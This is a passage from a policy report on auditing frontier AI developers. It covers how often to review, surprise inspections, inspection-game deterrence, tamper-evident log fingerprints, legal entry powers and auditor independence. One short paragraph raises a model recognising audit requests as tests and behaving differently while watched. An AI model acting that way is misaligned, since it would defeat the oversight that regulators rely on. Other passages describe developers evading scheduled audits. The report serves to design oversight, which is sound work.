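Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could report more often than every six months if it judged the risks severe or fast-changing. It would have little reason to, because the developer hires it and may not welcome extra criticism. Six months will probably become the normal interval unless the Under Secretary sets a shorter one by regulation. The bill's deadlines for supplemental reports should do more to speed up oversight. After such a report, the developer has seven days to say what it will do, and the IVO then has another seven to judge whether that is enough.

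ARI's quarterly filings come from the developer, so they provide data but do not replace an outside review. ARI modelled them on American securities law, under which listed companies report every quarter and disclose major events in between. It chose AI research for these filings because automating that research could speed up progress in every other area of risk and outpace any fixed cycle for setting standards. Government examiners would also review developers on a schedule, but ARI does not say how often. ARI doubts that the government could examine every developer continuously as the number of developers and models grows.

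Continuous monitoring by outsiders is still mostly an aspiration. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls its third level very difficult today and its fourth infeasible.

### How long a fault lasts between reviews

Suppose a regulator reviews a system at regular intervals of length *T*, and a fault starts at a random moment between two reviews. On average, half an interval passes before the next review. If each review has a chance *p* of finding the fault, regardless of what happened at earlier reviews, it takes 1/*p* reviews on average to find it. So after the first review, another 1/*p* − 1 intervals pass on average. The mean detection delay is therefore:

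*T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

The table applies this formula to the example assistant, with an 80 percent chance that a review finds the fault. The fault is a new kind of serious failure that the classifier does not recognize, and it occurs 10 times per million conversations, or 100 times a day.

| Time between reviews | Mean detection delay | Serious failures before discovery, on average |
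|---|---|---|
| One year | 9 months | 27,400 |
| Six months | 4.5 months | 13,700 |
| Three months | 2.25 months | 6,800 |
| One month | 23 days | 2,300 |

Some delays are much longer than these averages. Under yearly review, the first review misses one fault in five, and those faults then last at least another year.

The quality of the review matters as much as the interval. If *p* falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the mean delay under yearly review rises from 9 months to 18. Ordering more reviews without paying for more auditors is therefore risky. If the regulator doubles the number of reviews and the same auditors can do each one only half as well, *p* falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the mean delay rises from 9 months to 12.

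The formula also assumes that each review has an independent chance of finding the fault. Auditors who repeat the same tests will tend to miss the same things. For a fault outside the scope of the review, *p* is zero. Even a monthly audit of whether a developer follows its own framework may never find a kind of failure that the framework does not mention. The regulator should therefore have auditors change some of their methods from one review to the next.

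Auditors also need time to write up what they find. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks and offer only limited assurance. The paper covers internal auditors who report to the company's board, but external auditors are unlikely to work faster. If each report takes two months, a quarterly review has a real mean delay of more than four months, and monthly reviews would overlap.

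### How much changes in a year

Developers now replace their models much faster than auditors review them. Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026). At that pace, a developer would release about 30 models between yearly audits.

The new models are also far more capable. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, double about every 3.6 months, which means they grow about threefold in six months and tenfold in a year. The best public models can now manage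 tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend continues, their successors a year later will manage tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

The trend is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, which still implies a rise of between eight and thirteen times a year. But counting people's failed attempts raised the time horizons themselves by 28 to 47 percent. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the doubling time.

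This trend matters mainly when a developer replaces one model with another, since a model does not become more capable just because time passes. An auditor's finding that the example assistant cannot carry out a long cyberattack may stay true as long as the developer does not change the model or its tools, but it is weak evidence about a successor with ten times the time horizon.

How people use a model can also change quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite Anthropic, which reported in August 2025 that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. An audit plan written that summer and left unchanged for a year would have relied on outdated assumptions about the threat.

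### Reviews triggered by a change to the model

The delay formula assumes that faults start at random times, but many arrive with an update. A review straight after the update avoids waiting for the next scheduled one. Suppose auditors finish reviewing an update to the example assistant within two weeks and have an 80 percent chance of finding any fault in it. If they miss one, the yearly reviews can still find it, with the usual mean delay of nine months. The overall mean delay is then two weeks plus a fifth of nine months, or about 2.3 months. Quarterly reviews would give about the same delay, but they would take more work unless the developer made several such updates a year.

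It is hard to decide which updates should trigger a review. Under the FRONTIER Act, even a new feature or a new kind of fine-tuning can be a "substantial modification" if it calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. But the definition covers only changes in how a developer deploys a model, so it is unclear whether it includes further training that makes a chatbot more capable without changing its features. The definition is also circular, since someone has to judge whether a change needs a risk assessment before anyone has assessed the risk. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to write clearer criteria.

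The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a May version of the bill, leaves more of the decision to developers. It has each large developer describe in its own framework how it decides that it has modified a model enough to require a new transparency report. A developer in a hurry will be tempted to require one only for large changes.

A substantial modification does not automatically trigger an outside review under either the Illinois law or the FRONTIER Act. Under the federal bill, the Under Secretary may order one, but only for a very large developer.

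*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes tying reviews more closely to changes in a system, through what it calls live certification. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users access the model. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until auditors had reviewed the change. Similarly, in aviation, an organization must apply to amend its certificate if a change means that it no longer meets the requirements. The paper concedes that there is no agreement yet on how large a change to an AI system should require a new certificate.

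A licence can settle this for a single system. For the example assistant, a substantial modification could be any of these:

- The assistant gets a new tool or permission, such as the power to spend users' money.
- The developer publishes the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model.
- The developer replaces the model, or further training raises its score on a dangerous-capability test by more than the margin of error.
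- Several smaller changes since the last review add up to one of the above.

The last item stops a developer from dividing a large change into small ones. To apply it, auditors have to compare each new version with the one they last reviewed rather than the previous version, which may differ only slightly.

The definition of a substantial modification must also leave out routine repairs. Under the oversight plan for the example assistant, such a modification leads to at least 30 days of closer watch. If every update counted and the developer released one every 12 days, the assistant would never return to ordinary oversight, and the regulator would learn nothing from the fact that it was under closer watch.

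The regulator should not rely on the developer alone to report changes. At the second level in *Frontier AI Auditing*, auditors check that the model they examined is the one the public is using. Software could do this every day by comparing the live model's version and settings with those in the last review.

Scheduled reviews are still necessary because safety can get worse without any update, as when experienced safety staff leave or attackers find a new jailbreak. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends matching the interval between reviews to how fast each thing changes. Auditors would examine management, security and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and monitor the model's behaviour automatically. Gomez and colleagues reach a similar view, because findings about a model go out of date much faster than findings about how a company makes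 decisions.

### An experiment with extra inspections

A randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat gives reason for caution about the delay formula, which suggests that more reviews will always help if their quality stays the same. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator to test whether more inspections would make industrial plants obey pollution limits. They doubled the inspection rate for a treatment group and compared it with the other plants. The regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random, so its officials could not choose which plants in the group received them.

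The plants that received the extra inspections complied only slightly more. Duflo and colleagues suggest that the extra visits went to the wrong plants, because the random inspections found fewer extreme violators than inspections of plants that officials chose themselves. They estimate that officials were already concentrating their own visits heavily on the plants they expected to be the dirtiest. Those plants might receive ten inspections a year, while half of the plants received fewer than one.

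Duflo and colleagues then used the trial's results to model how the regulator chose its targets. In their simulations, inspections assigned by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure depends on the model's assumptions, so it is less certain than the trial's result. Officials achieved this reduction with poor information about which plants were polluting, and the study concludes that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

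A regulator of frontier AI has only a few developers to oversee, so it will visit all of them, but it must choose what to examine during each visit. Suppose auditors reviewing the example assistant have time to look closely at two of ten areas, and one of the ten contains a fault. If they choose at random, they have a 20 percent chance of picking the faulty area and an 80 percent chance of finding the fault once they look there, so *p* is 0.16. With yearly reviews, the mean delay in finding the fault is 69 months. Doubling the number of reviews cuts it to about 35 months. If complaints and monitoring data instead raise the chance of picking the faulty area to 60 percent, the delay falls to 19 months without extra reviews.

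Extra reviews may do more good in AI than they did in Gujarat, because a plant's managers can usually find out what their plant emits, while an AI developer may not know that its model has a fault and may be glad to fix it once a review finds it. The regulator should also choose some reviews at random, because auditors who look only where they expect trouble will miss faults that nobody suspects.

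### The burden on developers and the risk of box-ticking

The cost of more frequent reviews is small for a company as large as the example assistant's developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at its second level might cost $1 million or more. At $1 million each, 12 reviews a year would cost 0.6 percent of the developer's revenue. If one hidden fault of the kind described above appears each year, moving from yearly to half-yearly reviews would cost about $73 for each serious failure prevented. Moving from half-yearly to quarterly would cost about $290, and from quarterly to monthly about $1,750.

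Time is the tighter limit. Gomez and colleagues point out that each extra audit brings more interviews, document requests and checks on repairs, and that much of this work falls on the developer's safety and engineering staff. They also warn of "assurance fatigue", in which people who have to answer the same questions every quarter start to copy their previous answers. Gomez and colleagues found few documented cases of full audits more than once a year, even in high-risk industries.

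Qualified auditors are scarce too. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert to match each role in the development team (Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). A team that needs three months for a thorough review can review four developers once a year or one developer every quarter.

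Frequent audits may also make developers more guarded. Cooley warns companies that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to consider how legal privilege applies to the process. More reports give a company more reason to let lawyers draft its answers. The oversight plan is lenient towards minor faults that the developer reports and repairs itself, which should reduce this problem.

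Box-ticking is dangerous because the paperwork can look excellent while the system is failing. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had documented its risks and how it would handle incidents. In 2017 attackers broke in through known weaknesses the company had not repaired. An auditor who read only the documents could have approved them every quarter. Reviewers should therefore spend much of their time testing whether controls work, such as by sending the example assistant a forbidden request and checking whether anyone responds to the alert.

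### A review calendar for the example assistant

A sensible calendar combines a few thorough reviews with narrower ones that follow the evidence.

| When | What the review covers |
|---|---|
| Every day, by software | Whether the live model, its tools and its safety settings match those in the last review |
| Within two weeks of a substantial modification | The change and the parts of the system it could affect |
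| Every quarter | The two areas where complaints, incidents or monitoring data look worst, and one area chosen at random |
| Every year | The whole system, including management, security and the accuracy of the classifier |

If the yearly review also counts as one of the four quarterly ones, a year with two substantial modifications would involve one full review and five narrow ones. At $1 million for the full review and $300,000 for each narrow one, the reviews would cost $2.5 million, about an eighth of 1 percent of the developer's revenue. Auditors could also check the faulty feature every month while the assistant is under restricted use.

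The regulator should be slow to lengthen the intervals just because several reviews have found nothing, since the auditors may be missing faults. To check, it can plant harmless faults, such as wrongly labelled conversations, and count how many the auditors find. If they find 12 out of 20, *p* is about 0.6, and the mean delay under yearly review is 14 months instead of nine. Twenty planted faults give only a rough estimate, so the regulator should repeat the exercise with different faults each year and combine the results.

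## Audits without notice

The developer knows the dates of most reviews in the example assistant's calendar in advance. Notice gives an honest developer time to gather the right people and documents, but a less honest one can use it to clear a backlog of unread alerts, borrow staff from other teams and restore a safety check that it had dropped to save money. The auditors would then examine an unusually good week and report it as typical.

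Auditors see something closer to a developer's ordinary practice when they give no notice. The possibility of an unannounced audit also gives the developer a reason to comply with its licence between audits. AI companies rarely face that possibility today. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of outside assessments that use non-public information, and whether the results are published.

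### The inspection game

Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, when they began to analyse arms control. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party obeys a rule it would gain by breaking. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in auditing, accounting and environmental surveillance.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a simple version. A party that obeys the rule gains and loses nothing. If it breaks the rule, it gains *d* when the inspector misses the violation and loses *b* when the inspector finds it. Let β be the chance that a violation escapes detection. Breaking the rule then brings an average of *d*β − *b*(1 − β), and obeying is better if this is negative, which happens when:

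β < 1 / (1 + *d*/*b*)

To deter violations, the chance of detection must exceed *d*/(*b* + *d*), where *d* is what a firm gains from an undetected violation and *b* is what it loses from a detected one. If the gain is three times the loss, the inspector must catch more than 75 percent of violations.

Avenhaus also applies the theory to ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. A passenger who cares only about money is indifferent between paying and not paying when the chance of an inspection equals the fare divided by the fine. With a €3 fare and a €60 fine, that chance is one in 20. Munich's real figures roughly fitted the formula, yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors before they could check any tickets. AI auditors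 who always test a model from the same accounts would also be easy to recognize.

The regulator's incentives can also weaken deterrence. If every developer complies, audits look like a waste of money, so a regulator that decides each time whether to audit will tend to stop, and developers will notice. Avenhaus finds a similar result when checks sometimes produce harmful false alarms. Constant compliance is not a stable outcome if the inspector is free to skip the check, but it can be if the inspector always checks and credibly announces beforehand how strict the check will be. The regulator should therefore publish the average number of audits and the penalties, and keep only the dates and subjects secret.

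A fixed number of audits creates another weakness. If the law promised exactly two surprise audits a year, a developer that had received both by June could relax for the rest of the year. Von Stengel (2014) extends a classic game with the same constraint, in which an inspector must spread a given number of inspections over a larger number of periods.

### Which penalties would deter the example assistant's developer

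Suppose weak monitoring would save the developer $30 million a year, and the developer would keep all of it even if caught. Suppose also that audits occur at random, twice a year on average, and that each has a 70 percent chance of detecting the weak monitoring. Auditors would then detect it an average of 1.4 times a year, so the chance of at least one detection in a year is 1 − e^(−1.4), or about 75 percent.

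| Penalty if caught | Cost of the penalty | Average cost, allowing for the chance of escape | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fine | $1 million | $0.75 million | No |
| 7-day suspension | $38 million | $29 million | No, but only just |
| 14-day suspension | $77 million | $58 million | Yes |
| Fine of $1 million for each day since the fault began | Up to $365 million | $106 million | Yes, if the regulator can prove when it began |

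The single fine would not deter the developer even if detection were certain. The 7-day suspension would deter it if the chance of detection rose from 75 to 78 percent, which would take about 2.2 audits a year. The suspension would also be enough if the developer had to restore proper monitoring as soon as auditors caught the violation, because its average saving would then be only about $16 million.

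The 14-day suspension leaves more room for error, because it would still deter the developer if someone warned it before half of the audits, cutting the chance of detection to about 50 percent. But the developer has to believe that the regulator will impose the suspension. If it thinks there is only an even chance that officials would cut off so many users for two weeks, the average cost falls back to $29 million, which is too little to deter it.

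A daily fine, which the FRONTIER Act would allow, is a more believable threat because it leaves the service running. In this example, about $280,000 a day would be enough to deter the developer, but it is difficult to prove how long the fault lasted. If the developer's records went back only 30 days, a fine of $1 million a day would cost it $21 million on average, which is less than it saves. For that fine to deter, the records would have to go back about 45 days. Keeping records for longer can therefore deter more than raising the fine.

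If the developer instead knew the audit dates, it could restore proper monitoring for just the week before each audit and the week of the audit. With two audits a year, this would take about $2.3 million of the $30 million saving. The auditors would almost never find the fault, so a larger penalty would make little difference.

These calculations assume that the developer cheats when it expects to gain, but many failures are honest mistakes. The prospect of an audit can't deter a fault that nobody at the company knows about, though the audit may still find it. The calculations also omit damage to the company's reputation, which would make every penalty in the table a stronger deterrent.

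### How people behave when they know the schedule

American air monitoring provides unusually good evidence on the effects of announcing inspections in advance. To save money, many sites measured particles in the air only once every six days, and the Environmental Protection Agency published the calendar before each year began. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to measure pollution around 1,193 of these sites from 2001 to 2013 and found that it was 1.6 percent higher on days when the monitors were off. The gap grew to more than 7 percent when the previous month's readings had exceeded the annual limit, and it disappeared when they were far below it.

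The gap is unlikely to be a coincidence. Zou found no gap at sites that measured the air every day, nor at more than 800 sites that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When a six-day site shut down, the gap around it disappeared. Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap. They were about 10 percent more likely to issue air-quality warnings, which urge people to drive less and save energy, on monitored days. Sites that measured every third day had no clear gap, so more frequent checks may reduce gaming even when the dates are public.

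Some local agencies may also have switched off their own monitors at convenient times. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors and found clusters with suspiciously timed shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas. Auditors of an AI developer should look for the same pattern in its logs, because a gap during a bad week is more worrying than one at a random time.

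Restaurant inspections offer a more direct comparison. Los Angeles inspectors often visit several food businesses in the same building on the same day, so every business after the first can guess that an inspection is coming. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, found 16.3 percent more of the most serious violations when a business was the only one inspected in its building that day. In Las Vegas, Makofske (2021), in *Spoiled food and spoiled surprises*, found 31 percent more critical violations when a business came first in an inspector's visit than when it came later. Each business was compared with itself, so it is hard to attribute the difference to inspectors visiting the worst ones first.

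During the pandemic, Maricopa County in Arizona inspected food businesses in places such as hospitals and nursing homes by video at prearranged times. *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) tracked five violations that inspectors test for both by video and in person. The video inspections found 53 percent fewer of them, and the drop disappeared once inspectors returned in person. Violations of all kinds were then 28 percent above their earlier average, which suggests that businesses had let standards slip while they had little fear of being caught. The video format may explain part of the drop, because a camera can miss things. An AI regulator that examined developers only through scheduled video calls would both give them advance notice and risk missing what an in-person inspector would see.

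### Where surprise made little difference

*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017), a randomized trial in Denmark, found no clear benefit from surprise inspections. Each of the 23 hospitals had a date for a meeting with inspectors and assumed that the inspection would take place in the two days before it. Inspectors came at that time to 11 hospitals and about three months early to the other 12. Over 16,202 measurements, the hospitals inspected early met the standards 0.6 percentage points less often than the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of five points.

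However, the hospitals had little reason to prepare, because it was agreed that the results would not be public and could not affect accreditation. In the inspection game, *b* was close to zero, so hospitals that knew the date may have behaved much like those that did not. The trial is good evidence that surprise adds little when nothing depends on the result, but weaker evidence that it would add little for a developer that could lose $77 million.

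Surprise also matters less for some faults than for others. *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments* (Kosola, Kiviniemi and Lundén, 2022) examined 5,550 inspections of Finnish meat, fish and dairy plants. Severe faults were 2.4 times as common in unannounced inspections as in announced ones. The ratio was 9.2 for hygiene in storage areas and 7.8 for staff's working clothes, but only 2.2 for the plants' own sampling and testing. A manager can tidy a storeroom in an hour but can't produce months of missing test results. The study did not assign notice at random, so inspectors may have arrived unannounced more often at plants they distrusted.

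Once inspectors arrive, even unannounced, staff know they are being inspected. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during unannounced inspections with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. During inspection weeks, 7.03 percent of patients died within 30 days of admission, against 7.21 percent in the other weeks. After adjusting for patient differences, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions during inspections. The gap was larger in major teaching hospitals.

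The improvement did not seem to come from the things that inspectors check, such as infections. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that the researchers thought staff may simply have been more vigilant. Every inspection in the study was unannounced, so the study can't show whether surprise works better than notice. It does suggest that people behave differently while inspectors are in the building. Auditors should therefore secure records from previous weeks before they start observing staff.

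*Announced or Surprise Inspections and Oligopoly Competition* (Dechenaux and Andrew, 2019) models competing firms that can take steps to avoid detection, and finds that surprise inspections bring more compliance than announced ones only under some conditions. Surprise seems most useful when a violation is profitable, the penalty is heavy and the firm can quickly hide the evidence, all of which could be true of an AI developer.

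### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. Up to 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014). The fraud lasted for years because nobody tested the implants in a laboratory and the auditors always announced their visits. French regulators investigated after an unusually high number of ruptures, and recalled the implants in March 2010. An EU scientific committee later found no convincing medical reason to remove intact implants.

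The auditors worked for one of the EU's notified bodies. The law already allowed these bodies to visit manufacturers without notice, but they had never done so. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the old directive did not generally require them to make unannounced inspections, although they did have to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. A law on AI audits should therefore require some surprise visits instead of leaving them to the auditor's choice.

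The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013 on the audits and assessments* (2013) told notified bodies to start visiting without notice. They could visit an important supplier or subcontractor instead of the manufacturer if that would make the check more effective. Auditors of an AI system might similarly visit the cloud company that runs the model or the contractor whose staff read flagged conversations.

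The normal minimum was one surprise audit every three years. TEAM-NB (2015), an association of notified bodies, called for more frequent visits for high-risk devices, for types of device that often failed to meet the rules, and where specific information gave grounds for suspicion. NBRG (2015), another group of notified bodies, proposed a way to set the frequency from a device's risk class and past results while keeping visits unpredictable. MedTech Intelligence reported that each visit took at least two auditors and one day, and that the manufacturer paid. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 later required surprise audits at least once every five years. An audit every three or five years would be far too rare for the example assistant, because its developer would have a good chance of going any given year without one.

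Under the recommendation, auditors were also to compare the amount of approved raw material a manufacturer made or bought with the number of finished products. At PIP, this comparison could have shown that the company bought too little medical silicone for the implants it sold. Auditors of the example assistant can similarly find missing logs by comparing the number of logged conversations with the cloud company's computing records.

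### What a developer can hide within hours

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, often gives short notice of inspections rather than none. Under the Additional Protocol, which many states have signed, the agency normally gives at least 24 hours' notice before checking for undeclared activities. It can give two hours' notice for a building on a site where its inspectors are already working. Short notice can be enough because nuclear material is hard to move secretly and leaves traces that inspectors can find by wiping surfaces and testing the dust. The IAEA also leaves seals and cameras at many facilities to record what happens between visits.

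Australia has chosen a similar compromise for its hospitals. After a trial in 2017, it made short-notice assessments compulsory, with perhaps 48 hours' notice, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*. An AI developer could do a great deal to prepare for an audit in that time.

| What auditors want to see | How fast the developer could change it | What would reveal the change |
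|---|---|---|
| The live model's version and safety settings | Minutes | Daily automated checks and earlier tests from ordinary accounts |
| The classifier's cut-off and the readers' instructions | Minutes | Dated copies held outside the company |
| The number of people answering alerts | Hours | Shift and payroll records for earlier months |
| A backlog of unread alerts | A day or two | Times at which staff opened and closed each alert |
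| Logs of past conversations | Minutes, if the developer has the only copy | An outside copy or fingerprint of each day's logs |
| How the developer trained the model | Weeks or months | Training records and interviews |

For AI, good records matter even more than surprise, because a company can easily change a system's current state but would struggle to alter its history if someone outside the company holds a copy. A regulator with trustworthy logs could learn a lot from an announced audit, while one that arrived unannounced and found only the current settings would learn little about the previous month.

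Developers already produce much of the evidence inspectors would need. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a commentary on how the United States and China could check each other's laboratories, notes that AI companies routinely save logs of their experiments and computing jobs, and that most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could use AI agents to search this material for possible violations and examine the results themselves. The commentary is optimistic about how hard evasion would be, since a company that expects inspectors may move sensitive discussions to private phones.

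### How to run a surprise audit of the example assistant

Each day, the regulator's computer draws a random number from 1 to 183, and if it is a 1, an audit starts three days later. This produces an average of two audits a year, and a recent audit never makes the next one less likely. About 13 percent of years will have no audit, so the yearly review is still needed. The draw includes weekends and holidays because a developer is most likely to be short of staff then. Only a few officials should know the result, as one tip-off would spoil the audit. The regulator can keep a sealed record of the draw and release it afterwards to show that it did not pick the date to punish the developer.

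The regulator should also vary the subject. Avenhaus notes that arms control inspectors have to put more effort into the areas where violators gain the most from breaking the rules. For the assistant, these are probably the expensive safeguards, such as human review of alerts. The regulator should also choose one subject at random, as in the quarterly reviews.

Preserving the logs has to start long before the audit. Each day the developer's software computes a fingerprint of that day's logs and sends it to the regulator. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the logs, so the regulator can detect later editing without holding any private conversations. The licence should require the developer to keep settings, classifier scores and records of changes for at least a year, which would let the regulator prove how long a fault had lasted. A fingerprint can't show that the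 original logs were complete, so auditors also need to compare the logs with computing records.

In the weeks before the visit, auditors open ordinary customer accounts from different places, with different payment methods, and send the assistant a set of test requests. During the visit, they send the same requests to the model the developer shows them. A model's answers vary between attempts, so a single difference proves nothing. But if the assistant refuses a dangerous request 198 times out of 200 in the developer's office and only 180 times out of 200 through ordinary accounts, the developer would have to explain the gap, because chance would almost never produce one that large.

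The regulator vets the auditors in advance and gives the developer a list of approved people. When the auditors arrive, the developer's security desk confirms their identity by calling a number it already holds, to guard against impostors. The auditors work on computers in the building that let them read files but not change them, and any copies of sensitive material stay in the building.

In the first hour, before they meet any managers, auditors record the model's version, its safety settings, the classifier's cut-off and the queue of open alerts. They compare these with the previous day's automated record. Managers may call a lawyer, but the auditors should be able to copy the settings before the lawyer arrives.

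Auditors choose which staff to interview and see them separately, without their managers. Asking about a particular event works better than asking about policy. An employee who handles alerts can show what happened to the last serious one, and the auditors can check that account against the log. The licence should forbid the developer from punishing anyone for what they say.

Even when an audit surprises the developer, the model may recognize it as a test from the style of the requests. Requests adapted from real conversations are harder to recognize than invented ones. Auditors should also examine how the model behaved in ordinary use before the audit, when it was not being tested. Neither method fully solves the problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that only its highest level of assurance, which is not yet feasible, could rule out serious deception by the developer itself.

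Surprise audits need not add much to the cost of oversight. The assistant is already scheduled for three narrow quarterly reviews at about $300,000 each, and the regulator could replace two of them with surprise audits of similar size.

### Which laws allow entry without notice

In the EU, national authorities that check products on the market can make unannounced on-site inspections and obtain samples under a cover identity. The AI Act extends these powers to AI systems and lets the authorities use them remotely, which would cover tests from ordinary accounts. The authorities have less to check until the Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems begin. For general-purpose models, the Act lets the European Commission demand information and evaluate a model, but it doesn't provide for surprise visits to the developer's offices.

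In the United States, neither Illinois's yearly audits nor those in the FRONTIER Act appear to give auditors the right to arrive unannounced, so a developer can agree on a date with the auditor it hires. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) outline a stronger system for AI security, in which a new federal institute would inspect developers in person and government experts would try to break into their networks. This system would need an act of Congress, and they expect it to achieve the most security and impose the heaviest burden on industry of the options they compare.

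American constitutional law limits unannounced visits but does not rule them out. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors generally need a warrant if an employer refuses to let them in. They can get one by showing that they chose the workplace under a neutral plan, even without evidence of a particular violation, and a judge can issue it without telling the employer first. A random draw of dates is a neutral plan of this kind, so the regulator could audit without notice and still comply with the ruling.

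The US Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it counted only four (liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards) and refused to add hotels. A licensing law might eventually bring AI developers into this group, but a regulator should not rely on that happening. The licence can also require the developer to agree in advance to visits. Such a condition is more likely to survive a challenge if it limits where auditors may go, what they may copy and how long they may stay.

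### Security and disruption

The most serious practical objection is security, because a frontier model's weights are worth stealing and every extra person with access could leak them. But most surprise audits do not require access to the weights. Auditors can check logs, settings and staffing without them, and can confirm the model's identity from a fingerprint. AI Frontiers argues that inspectors would change little because states can already steal AI companies' secrets fairly easily. This is a weaker reply, because developers also have to protect their secrets from competitors and criminals.

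Disruption is a smaller problem. If an audit takes 20 employees away from their work for two days, two audits a year take up 80 working days, which is minor for a company with $2 billion in revenue. But those employees may be hard to replace, and a visit during a cyberattack could make the attack worse. The developer should be able to ask for a delay of up to 48 hours during a real emergency, but only after the auditors have copied the settings and secured the logs. The regulator should count these requests, since a developer that reports an emergency at every audit is probably hiding something.

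## Who the auditors are and what they may see

An audit of the example assistant, announced or not, depends on auditors who can recognize a safety control that is documented but not in place. They also need enough access to find the problem and enough protection to report it. Few people can audit a frontier model this way, and many of them have worked for a developer.

### What an independent expert needs

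Few people have both kinds of skill needed to audit a frontier model. Technical evaluators know how models behave and how attackers get around their safeguards. People trained in assurance know how to test whether a company's controls work and what counts as evidence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits.

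*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that an organization without all the necessary skills should hire subcontractors or join a consortium. To audit the example assistant, a firm that is good at checking records might work with a nonprofit that specializes in jailbreaks. One of them should be responsible for the whole report, because otherwise each may assume that the other has covered a difficult area. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could subcontract parts of an assessment but would remain responsible for all of it.

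An auditor's income is the best-known source of conflicts of interest, but an auditor may also own shares in the developer, hope to work there, or have helped design the controls under review. For the yearly compliance audit, the US House bill would bar the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and would ban payments that depend on the result. It does not expressly stop a firm from auditing a framework it helped write, though the firm would have to list its staff's conflicts of interest in the report.

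Auditors also need protection from retaliation. A developer that dislikes a finding can cut off access, end the contract or sue. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes legal "safe harbors" for auditors who work in good faith and follow established practices.

The FRONTIER Act would protect IVOs mainly from lawsuits by victims of a catastrophe caused by a model the IVO had assessed. Victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury, and would have to show wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. This might persuade cautious firms to enter the market, but it would also remove a reason to be careful. The Act would not clearly protect an IVO if a developer sued it over a harsh report and no catastrophe had happened. The bill's rules on assessments also do not stop a developer from replacing its IVO after such a report, although the Under Secretary might be able to add a rule against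 this.

Three conditions could improve the example assistant's licence. The developer may not dismiss an auditor without the regulator's consent, may not sue over a finding made in good faith, and must maintain the auditor's access until the report is filed. The developer should still have a chance to correct factual errors. Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it before the Under Secretary received it.

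### What each kind of access can show

| Access | What auditors can establish | What they cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | That a particular failure can happen | How often it happens to real users, or why |
| Internal model | What the model could do if its safeguards failed | Whether the monitoring around the public version works |
| Logs | How often recorded failures happened and how fast staff responded | Whether the developer recorded everything |
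| Documents | What the developer decided and promised | Whether anyone follows the documents |
| Staff | How people work in practice | Anything that staff do not know or are afraid to say |

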